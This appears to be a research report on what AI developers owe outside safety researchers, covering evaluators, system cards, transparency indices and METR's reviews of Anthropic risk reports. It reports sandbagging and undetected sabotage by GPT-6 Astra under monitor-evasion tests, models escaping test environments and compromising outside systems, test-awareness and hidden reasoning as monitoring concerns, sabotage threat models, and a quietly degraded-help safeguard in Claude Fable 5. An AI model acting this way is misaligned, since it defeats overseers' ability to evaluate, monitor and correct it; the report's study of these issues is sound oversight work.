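# Disclosure duties of AI developers toward third-party safety researchers

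## Who are the outside researchers, and why might developers owe them anything?

Developers of advanced AI models know far more about them than anyone else. They choose the training data, test new versions before release and keep the records when something goes wrong. A disclosure duty is an obligation to share some of this information or give access to the model itself. Here it would benefit third-party (or outside) researchers, meaning anyone who studies a model's safety without working for its developer or answering to it.

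Outside researchers depend on disclosure because of how companies supply AI. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send text and read the replies. Researchers call this black-box access. It is enough to catch a model giving dangerous advice, but it reveals little about how the developer trained the model, what the developer found in its own tests or which versions it never released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that at the end of 2025 most outside testers of the most capable ("frontier") models still had only the access of an ordinary user.

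### Four groups of researchers

The most visible outsiders are evaluators, who test a model or its safeguards, usually under an agreement with the developer. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, a nonprofit lab launched in October 2024 according to its co-founder's profile (SCAI, *Jacob STEINHARDT*), builds open-source tools for analysing AI systems. Since autumn 2026, a few evaluators have become embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices or systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a METR team, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat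 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed with four assessors.

Outside researchers may not be fully independent of the developers they assess. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free model time from them. Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs the developer's goodwill to get access, and Brundage and colleagues list that dependence as a potential conflict of interest.

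An auditor, by contrast, checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a particular statement is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluation" to mean any measurement of a model or the company behind it. An audit of a frontier developer would do both, with deep access to non-public material. They concluded that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, and pointed to outside reviews of developers' risk assessments as early examples of its lowest level. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with catastrophic risk from models automating research and development, so the same organisation can be an evaluator on one project and a reviewer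 on the next. AVERI, a think tank that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is among those pushing for fuller audits. It studies what the standards should be but does not conduct audits, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

Governments have their own testers, who may be independent of developers but still subject to politics. A speaker on Lawfare counted ten AI safety institutes or similar state-backed scientific offices, of which only the EU's AI Office is a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been building a testing team since November 2023 and can draw on national security knowledge that private evaluators lack. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests models before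 release under agreements with developers, including the three companies in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried a report that its officials had recently begun giving the White House informal reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

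That leaves the academics, journalists and hobbyists who have no agreement with anyone. In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, the researcher Shayne Longpre uses "third party" for roughly this group, and classes the UK institute and OpenAI's own network of testers as a "second party". This report uses the broader sense, which covers every outsider. Longpre values unaffiliated testers partly for their numbers, since doctors, lawyers and ordinary users around the world will notice flaws that a small expert team would miss. They are also the most independent. But they lack protection, because a company can ban or sue someone who probes its product without permission. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do so when the testing is in good faith.

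### Access, information and freedom to report

People who call for "transparency" toward researchers often run together three things that a developer can grant or refuse separately.

Access means being able to work with the model. Grey-box access falls between black-box use and full inspection. It might include fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), the probabilities behind each output, or the model's raw chain of thought (the unsummarised text it writes while reasoning toward an answer). White-box access lets a researcher inspect or change the weights and the model's internal activity. The version a researcher gets also matters, because early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) can behave differently from the product on sale. Structured access is the general term for controlled use through an interface or a secure setting, without handing over the weights.

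Information is what the developer knows and can write down or explain. Developers publish some of it in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short, structured document on a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is a much longer report that accompanies a release and describes testing, risks and safeguards. Developers share other information only with selected reviewers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's risk report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This material helped METR judge the company's argument in ways that running the model could not.

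Freedom to report means that researchers can tell others what they found. The usual limit on this freedom is a redaction right, a contract term that lets the developer remove information from an evaluator's report. Some contracts go further and require the developer to approve the whole publication.

A researcher can have extensive access to a model but little freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that external assessors of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, direct access to the chain of thought. However, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. A university researcher with a paid account is free to publish but has only black-box access. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed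 by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, lists employee-level access, independence and public release of findings as separate conditions, so meeting one would not make up for missing another.

### Where a duty could come from

The source of a duty determines who can enforce it. Law binds developers whether or not they agree, and the state can punish a breach. For example, Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois statute that will require large developers to commission outside audits from 2028. A contract binds only those who sign it, and it can restrict the researcher more than the company. The excerpts that OpenAI published from its agreements deal mostly with what the assessor must keep secret and what the assessor must submit for approval.

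Public pledges cover more than contracts but are less binding. In September 2026 several heads of frontier companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. A company that falls short of such a promise risks mainly its reputation, and it is usually the first to interpret what the promise meant. The remaining source of obligation is moral argument, and developers themselves use moral language. Daniela Amodei's foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) includes the sentence "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work." She says the debt is to the public and does not mention researchers. The general argument has to show whether owing the public an honest accounting also means owing something to the people able to check it.

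### The case for a duty

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers offer outside tests as evidence that their models are safe.
2. The public bears much of the risk if the models are not safe.
3. Only the developer holds the evidence that would settle the matter.
4. Whoever exposes others to a serious risk, and asks for their trust, owes them a real means of checking.
5. Developers therefore owe independent researchers, acting on the public's behalf, enough access, information and freedom to report to check their safety claims.

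OpenAI wrote in 2025 that third-party assessments "help validate safety claims", and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, holds that they may help to confirm such claims "in appropriate contexts". If a company takes credit for outside scrutiny, readers need to know how much the researchers could see. Merely saying that outsiders tested a model tells the public little, especially since staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, judged the science too young for independent tests to certify any system as safe. But a developer could avoid a duty based only on this argument by inviting no outside researchers and citing no outside tests, so the duty has to rest mainly on the risk and on who holds the evidence.

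In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their intended test environments and compromised the systems of other organisations, which had not agreed to take part in any experiment. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credited the companies for reporting the incidents but noted that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. Buying access to the finished product would not have helped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught failures that arose much earlier in development.

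Even a well-equipped government tester can end up relying on the company's word. Before the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem in the model's safeguards and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. The UK institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI may well have been right, but its assurance would have looked the same from outside if it had been mistaken.

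The founders of Transluce argue that evidence should go to outsiders, even though developers employ capable safety staff, because companies cannot be the main judges of their own safety while their commercial priorities conflict with it. Brundage and colleagues add, less accusingly, that a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. They also question whether most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do the whole job, and would prefer private auditors under public supervision. The recent troubles of the American centre give some support to dividing the work.

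The moral step in the argument, about risk and trust, is the most open to doubt, because we do not usually think that a company owes its files to any stranger who asks. But the argument requires only that competent people outside the company's control can see enough to check it. This does not give any particular researcher a right to the model's weights. An academic without an agreement has a stronger claim to be left alone while testing the public product than to be given deep access.

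### Objections and replies

After the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for public comments on AI accountability, its *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) recorded that commenters saw lack of access to system components as one of the chief barriers. The agency agreed that independent evaluators would sometimes need documentation, data, code and models, and perhaps an explanation of how a company makes decisions, but it made access conditional on protecting intellectual property, privacy and security. The main objections to a disclosure duty grow out of conditions like these.

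Most discussions start with trade secrets. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it cannot publish for commercial reasons, and a rival could profit from them. Yet companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing the methods used in those cases, such as letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Developers could then limit who sees their secrets and what those people may repeat, without refusing access altogether. Financial auditing is also a warning, since auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients failed to stop Enron.

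Theft of the weights is a more serious worry, because a thief could remove the safeguards and nobody could recall the copy. Every extra person or system with access adds some risk. The usual reply is that structured access lets researchers work without taking the weights away, under security controls like those OpenAI already requires for sensitive tests. A better reply comes from the research group ARC, which told the NTIA that auditors need to simulate what a malicious actor could do with a stolen model. If theft is a realistic danger, someone independent should find out how bad it would be, and that requires deeper access than customers have.

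Published findings can also help people who want to do harm, for example by explaining how to defeat a safeguard. Developers already withhold details of how models might assist with biological or chemical weapons. This risk is a reason for care over publication, but it has little bearing on whether researchers should be allowed to investigate in the first place. The AI Evaluator Forum letter accepts redaction to protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information and intellectual property, provided that it is time-limited and goes no further than those interests require. Without such limits, a developer could also remove findings because they were embarrassing. Boards and, in some cases, regulators can still read the full version.

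Cost and delay are harder to dismiss. The UK institute estimated that light, automated testing takes one to two weeks, including reporting, and that the most thorough kind can take several weeks, which is a long time for developers racing to release a model. Some tests are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), an evaluator who wanted to measure whether models could exploit unpublished software flaws estimated that information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

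One way to limit the work is to run slower tests only when quick ones turn up something worrying, as the UK institute planned to do. Another is to start during training, so that the work does not pile up in the last days before a launch. Large developers can afford a good deal of outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment by each company at $1 billion or more over five years. A smaller developer could not match that, and a careful developer that pays for scrutiny will be at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. Brundage and colleagues conclude that participation needs to be wide. On that view, unequal cost is an argument for a duty that binds the whole industry.

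## What do model cards and system cards tell researchers, and how are they used?

A researcher who has no agreement with a developer depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish. The best-known format is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to discoveries like Joy Buolamwini's. As a graduate student, she noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. People found these faults only after the products were in use, and the documentation had given them little warning.

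### The model card, field by field

The proposed card has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer writes there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version and type, the training method, the licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | The groups of people, equipment and surroundings that might change how well the model works |
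| Metrics | How the developer measures performance, which cut-off scores it uses, and how it estimates variation in the results |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least how the data are spread across the relevant factors |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as age with sex |
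| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, the risks the developer foresaw, and what it did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining warnings and advice |

The quantitative analyses are central to the proposal. Suppose a smile detector is right about 98% of 900 lighter-skinned faces and 68% of 100 darker-skinned faces. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and a developer who published only that figure would hide the detector's failure on darker-skinned faces. Mitchell and colleagues compared the problem to car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely to suffer serious head injuries.

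A completed card also gives a researcher much of what they need to repeat a test, including the model's version, the dataset, the measure and the cut-off score. But the format had gaps from the start. Mitchell and colleagues did not include outside safety researchers among their intended readers, who ranged from software developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions. They accepted that developers might be unable to provide details of training data, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. For fuller information about data, they referred readers to datasheets, separate documents that can cover details such as who labelled a dataset's examples, what instructions they had and what they earned.

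### From model card to system card

A model card describes one model, but most people use models through products. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* therefore covers both an image generator and the safeguards around it, such as refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers that screen users' prompts. OpenAI had already published a system card for DALL·E 2, and in a footnote it credited both model cards and earlier system cards.

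The wider scope matters because a developer can build two different products from the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, so a test of one configuration would not show how the other behaves.

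*Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts documents of this kind by whether they cover data, a model, a system or a particular use of AI. Companies don't separate these categories as clearly. As Brundage and colleagues note, people often call a system card a model card, and documents under either name tend to mix information about the model with information about the system.

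A model card helps someone decide whether to use a model, whereas a frontier developer's system card largely explains why the company thought a release was safe enough. The length of a system card can also be a problem. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, even a regular reader of these documents skipped parts of the 319-page card for Claude Fable 5.

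### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. It opens with a seven-point safety overview, most of which is favourable to OpenAI. Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stays more reliably within what users have authorised.

Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. It is also harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the company's monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. This is useful to researchers,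 who would have had trouble establishing it themselves because the monitors read the raw chain of thought, which ordinary customers do not see.

The part on data and training is three short paragraphs long. OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and taught the model to reason by reinforcement learning (training through rewards). OpenAI names no dataset there and gives no figure for the amount of data or computing power. It also omits how the data is distributed across relevant groups, which Mitchell and colleagues suggested as the minimum to disclose.

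OpenAI then says that while its own staff were using Astra, it encrypted checkpoints, monitored the model's activity for misbehaviour and paused any work that did not comply with the new rules. Model cards had no place for this information, which covers a period when outsiders normally have no access to a model. But OpenAI does not say how much work it paused or for how long, and readers cannot check that the monitoring worked as described.

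The safety tests that follow measure how often Astra responds acceptably to difficult conversations based on real ones from OpenAI's products. OpenAI sensibly runs them without the surrounding safeguards, to find out how the model itself behaves. A researcher with an ordinary account cannot repeat the tests, because customers get the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing, so researchers cannot measure progress by comparing cards.

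Part of Astra's lead over OpenAI's earlier models in the jailbreak results comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would defeat the earlier models, then ran old and new models on the same prompts. As OpenAI points out, the older models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and the results on those are better evidence. In a further test, the attackers could adapt over many attempts, and Astra passed only if it resisted every one.

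OpenAI also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. The defence's success rate against OpenAI's own automated attacker rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about two in a thousand attacks would get through instead of about 38. Human attackers may find methods that the automated one did not. OpenAI also ran tests with Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, so at least some of this evidence did not come from OpenAI alone.

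To test alignment (whether the model acts as its developer and users intend), OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Outsiders cannot verify the comparison because they have neither the tasks nor the system that raised the flags.

OpenAI kept changing the document after publication. On 9 September it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and removed a chart it thought confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the test. Anyone who copied the scores in the first three weeks has the wrong ones. OpenAI has made HealthBench public, so this was one of the few results that outsiders could have checked, but OpenAI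 does not say who noticed the mistake.

### Studies of what the documents contain

Most models come with far less documentation than Astra. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 42.8% of the model repositories had a card, but those repositories accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites the same analysis as evidence that cards are weak on limitations and evaluation procedures, the parts a safety researcher would look for first. It also cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance independent users got.

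Smaller and newer studies conflict. In a manual inspection of 500 cards, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that about 81% had none of the expected information under "model details" and that 80% gave no insight into the training process. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covered 100 cards from the same website and found the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in more than 90% of them. Much of the difference is probably due to which cards each team chose and how much text it counted as an answer. Even in the more favourable sample, only about one card in five had anything on interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs). *Model Hubs and Beyond* also found that better-documented models did not consistently perform better on tests.

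*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared 26 guidelines on AI and ethics with existing research on model cards and with ten published cards. Developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability, and tended to overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards because of unequal performance between groups, so developers often use the format without serving its main purpose.

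When a company's public documentation doesn't mention a safety test, outside researchers can't tell whether the company ran it. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators for tests related to children, explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Among the systems that had a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and abuse material. The paper stresses that other companies may well have safeguards they do not describe.

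### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on all the information they make public, including their cards. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third and most recent edition, and it uses 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific item that a company could disclose, and the company earns a point if its disclosure is good enough. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing power and labour. The others cover the model, its release, and its use and effects.

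For *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford CRFM contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those scored submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Companies could then clarify their practices. The scores refer to models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they do not cover the system cards of 2026.

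The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that released their models' weights were not always open about other things. Among these companies, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are more influential, averaged 30.

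Average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in method account for some of this movement. In 2024 the index team began asking companies for reports, and the companies responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the team revised the indicators, added companies that scored poorly and, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, set stricter standards for several disclosures. But some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon's fell by only 2 under the same new rules.

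For checking safety claims, the detailed results matter more than the ranking. Companies usually published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail about method for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it had memorized the test questions during training.

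Companies were also secretive about how people use their models and what effects this has. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that public information about these effects is becoming more important as companies privately share more of what they know.

A high score on an index like this would not show that a company tests its models well, because a company can fully describe a weak test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results from many sources in one format, warns that developers may pass off complete documentation as evidence of good evaluation.

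### Late and missing cards

Outsiders most need a card on the day a model becomes available, but companies have sometimes released models without one. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, and told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card. Its spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

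Google's explanation is weak, because people were already using the model and the label did not reduce the risk to them. OpenAI had a better argument, since a model less capable than those already on sale may add little danger, but outsiders would need to see test results to confirm this. Each company decided for itself whether its release needed documentation, a freedom that newer laws have begun to limit.

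OpenAI now documents some products by adding to an existing card. It described the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September 2026, and added its "dots" agents a week later. This avoids repeating material that applies to the whole family, but a researcher looking for information on GPT-6 Luna has to know to open the Astra card.

### How researchers use the documents

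There is little direct evidence about how researchers use these documents. Much of the research on use instead measures how popular models are. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models and found a moderate effect on downloads. *Learning From the Best* (2026) studied what popular models on Hugging Face have in common. The card content that mattered most helped people understand a model, try it out, trace related work and cite it. Of 18 popular cards examined more closely, 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse.

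These findings suggest that good documentation helps people choose a model, although popular models may also attract better documentation. Downloads are a poor measure of how safety researchers use cards, because people can download a model without reading its card or study the card without downloading the model. It would be more informative to interview safety researchers about which parts of the cards they rely on and what they do when a claim looks doubtful.

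In some publicly known cases, however, outside readers have found something important in a system card. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Fable 5 that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build a training pipeline. Its reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and on 10 June Willison (2026) shared it on his blog under a title warning that users would never know if Fable stopped helping them. Anthropic changed the safeguard the next day. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records that such requests would go to one of its Opus models instead.

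The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the criticism influenced Anthropic. The original safeguard could also have undermined outside testing. A researcher who measured Fable's ability to do AI research might have got a low score without knowing whether the model or the hidden safeguard caused it. Readers could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, which is a good argument for long system cards even if few people read them in full.

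The Norwegian research laboratory Simula studied the same document more systematically, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. When Simula published its analysis, nobody outside Anthropic could test the models, because the company had shut them down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export control order. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders could not have reproduced several of the strongest results even while the models were available. Some results depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers could not select.

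Simula also objected to how bad news was presented. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic disclosed this result but gave it too little emphasis, placing it beneath what the analysts considered a reassuring headline. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The analysts also credited Anthropic with saying more than its competitors about overlap between training and test data, although it had stopped disclosing some details.

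A reader can also use a card to challenge the company's conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed Anthropic's November card two days after the model's release. He disputed the company's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI autonomy. He cited METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

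Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biology threshold, but he found the evidence incomplete. Graders in one exercise estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He asked what higher number would have changed the company's decision. Without that information, a researcher can see the scores rise from one card to the next but cannot tell how close the scores are to the point at which Anthropic would act.

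## How much of a developer's own evidence must outsiders see to check its safety claims?

Anthropic's November card did not give the biology score at which the company would have acted, and readers need more than a threshold to check a result. A developer could supply many of the necessary details in a few more lines of a system card. Developers are reluctant to publish others, which concern training methods, internal incidents or unreleased models. Anthropic has therefore let METR read some of the material behind its risk reports and publish an opinion on the reports. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, and they show some of what the public reports left out.

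### What makes a test result checkable

Suppose a developer announces that a new model completed 40% of 50 difficult laboratory-planning tasks, and concludes that the model is safe to release. The figure means little unless readers know which checkpoint the developer tested and which safeguards were on. Researchers also need to see a few of the tasks, along with answers that earned credit, to judge how relevant the test is to the danger in question.

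The number of attempts a model gets at each task can greatly change its score. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task, it will score about 20% with a single attempt. If it gets ten independent attempts at each task and the developer counts any success, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer could truthfully publish either number. The number of tasks matters too, because a score of 40% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 26% to 54%.

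Testers use the word "elicitation" for the tools and effort that go into drawing out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on computer tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) suggests that the model might reliably complete many hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that took a vote over 1,000 of its answers. Anthropic's system card had no results for any such setup. The reviewers called this a minor issue because the setup would be impractical and hour-long software tasks are still far from dangerous sabotage.

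Readers need a human baseline to interpret the score. A score of 40% would be worrying if specialists averaged 30%, but much less so if first-year students averaged 90%. Readers also need to know what score would have changed the developer's decision, and whether the developer set that threshold before seeing the results. If the threshold was 50%, a score of 40% on 50 tasks is too close to be reassuring.

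McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned requirements like these into STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that followed the standard would explain the threat, show a sample question, and describe how it graded the answers. It would identify the model version and the safeguards in place, and describe how it elicited the model's capabilities. It would also report the uncertainty in its scores, compare them with human performance or explain why it could not, and state what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The standard comes with a three-page template, so following it should not be a great burden.

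STREAM would make a developer's account complete enough to assess, but readers would still have to trust that it was accurate. STREAM also deals with individual tests, whereas the case for a model's safety may depend on how the developer trained it or whether monitoring would catch it misbehaving. In June 2025, METR set out its views on the wider question of what information outsiders need in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*

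Later that year METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Several items concerned ways in which a low test score could be misleading:

- The developer had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its scores on dangerous abilities.
- The model had no undisclosed tools or features that would make it much more capable, such as a notepad that many copies could share.
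- The model had never deliberately underperformed in tests, even at earlier checkpoints, and the developer's monitoring should have detected it if it had.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that the developer had seen internally.

Other items concerned whether the chain of thought was a reliable guide to the model's reasoning. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic had altered or summarised it, and whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception. Such a penalty might have taught the model to stop mentioning deceptive plans while still making them.

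METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it asked the company to make them available to its own employees, who would be well placed to notice a false one. This takes a developer almost no effort and makes lying to reviewers riskier.

### October 2025: the pilot review

In its pilot report, Anthropic considered nine ways a misaligned model could commit sabotage, meaning actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model could poison the training data of its successors or leave hidden weaknesses in code. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It based this conclusion on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

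METR spent about ten weeks on its review. It read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic used to rule that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. It could also talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint. METR agreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim about complex tasks and mostly agreed with the other two claims.

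The review's main disagreement with Anthropic concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive model would have to work out its strategy in writing, where monitors could see it. The reviewers replied that avoiding any mention of bad motives might become a habit that needed no written planning, especially if training had discouraged the model from writing about them. They also thought Opus 4 might be able to recognise a test without saying so, which would weaken the alignment tests Anthropic relied on.

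Much therefore depended on how training had affected the chain of thought. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The follow-up questions also exposed miscommunication inside the company. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

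METR's testing, however much it did, would probably not have revealed this, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model. A reader of the original draft could not have found it either. It was discovered because an outsider knew what to ask and the company was willing to look again.

The public report omitted technical details about how Anthropic filtered data, trained its models and changed them between generations, as well as the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked the redactions where they occurred and asked METR to comment on them. METR considered them reasonable because the details would plausibly have helped competitors and would have added little to public understanding.

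Only two kinds of redacted information mattered to METR's assessment: the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1, and an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The estimate mattered because a modest increase would make a sudden jump in dangerous abilities less likely. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public that it had shared the estimate with METR, but did not publish the estimate itself. METR received details of the method but could not directly verify the result, so the public had to rely on METR, which was relying on Anthropic's estimate.

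METR also tried to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact those volunteers and other staff privately. By publication it had interviewed only one person, whose beliefs were broadly consistent with the company's answers. One interview is very little evidence about a company with many separate research teams.

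### March 2026: doubts about the alignment tests

METR (2026) published its next review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, on 12 March. Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted version of the report, along with other private material that METR reused in its May review.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned that Anthropic's alignment tests were not sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in them partly because it recognised they were tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

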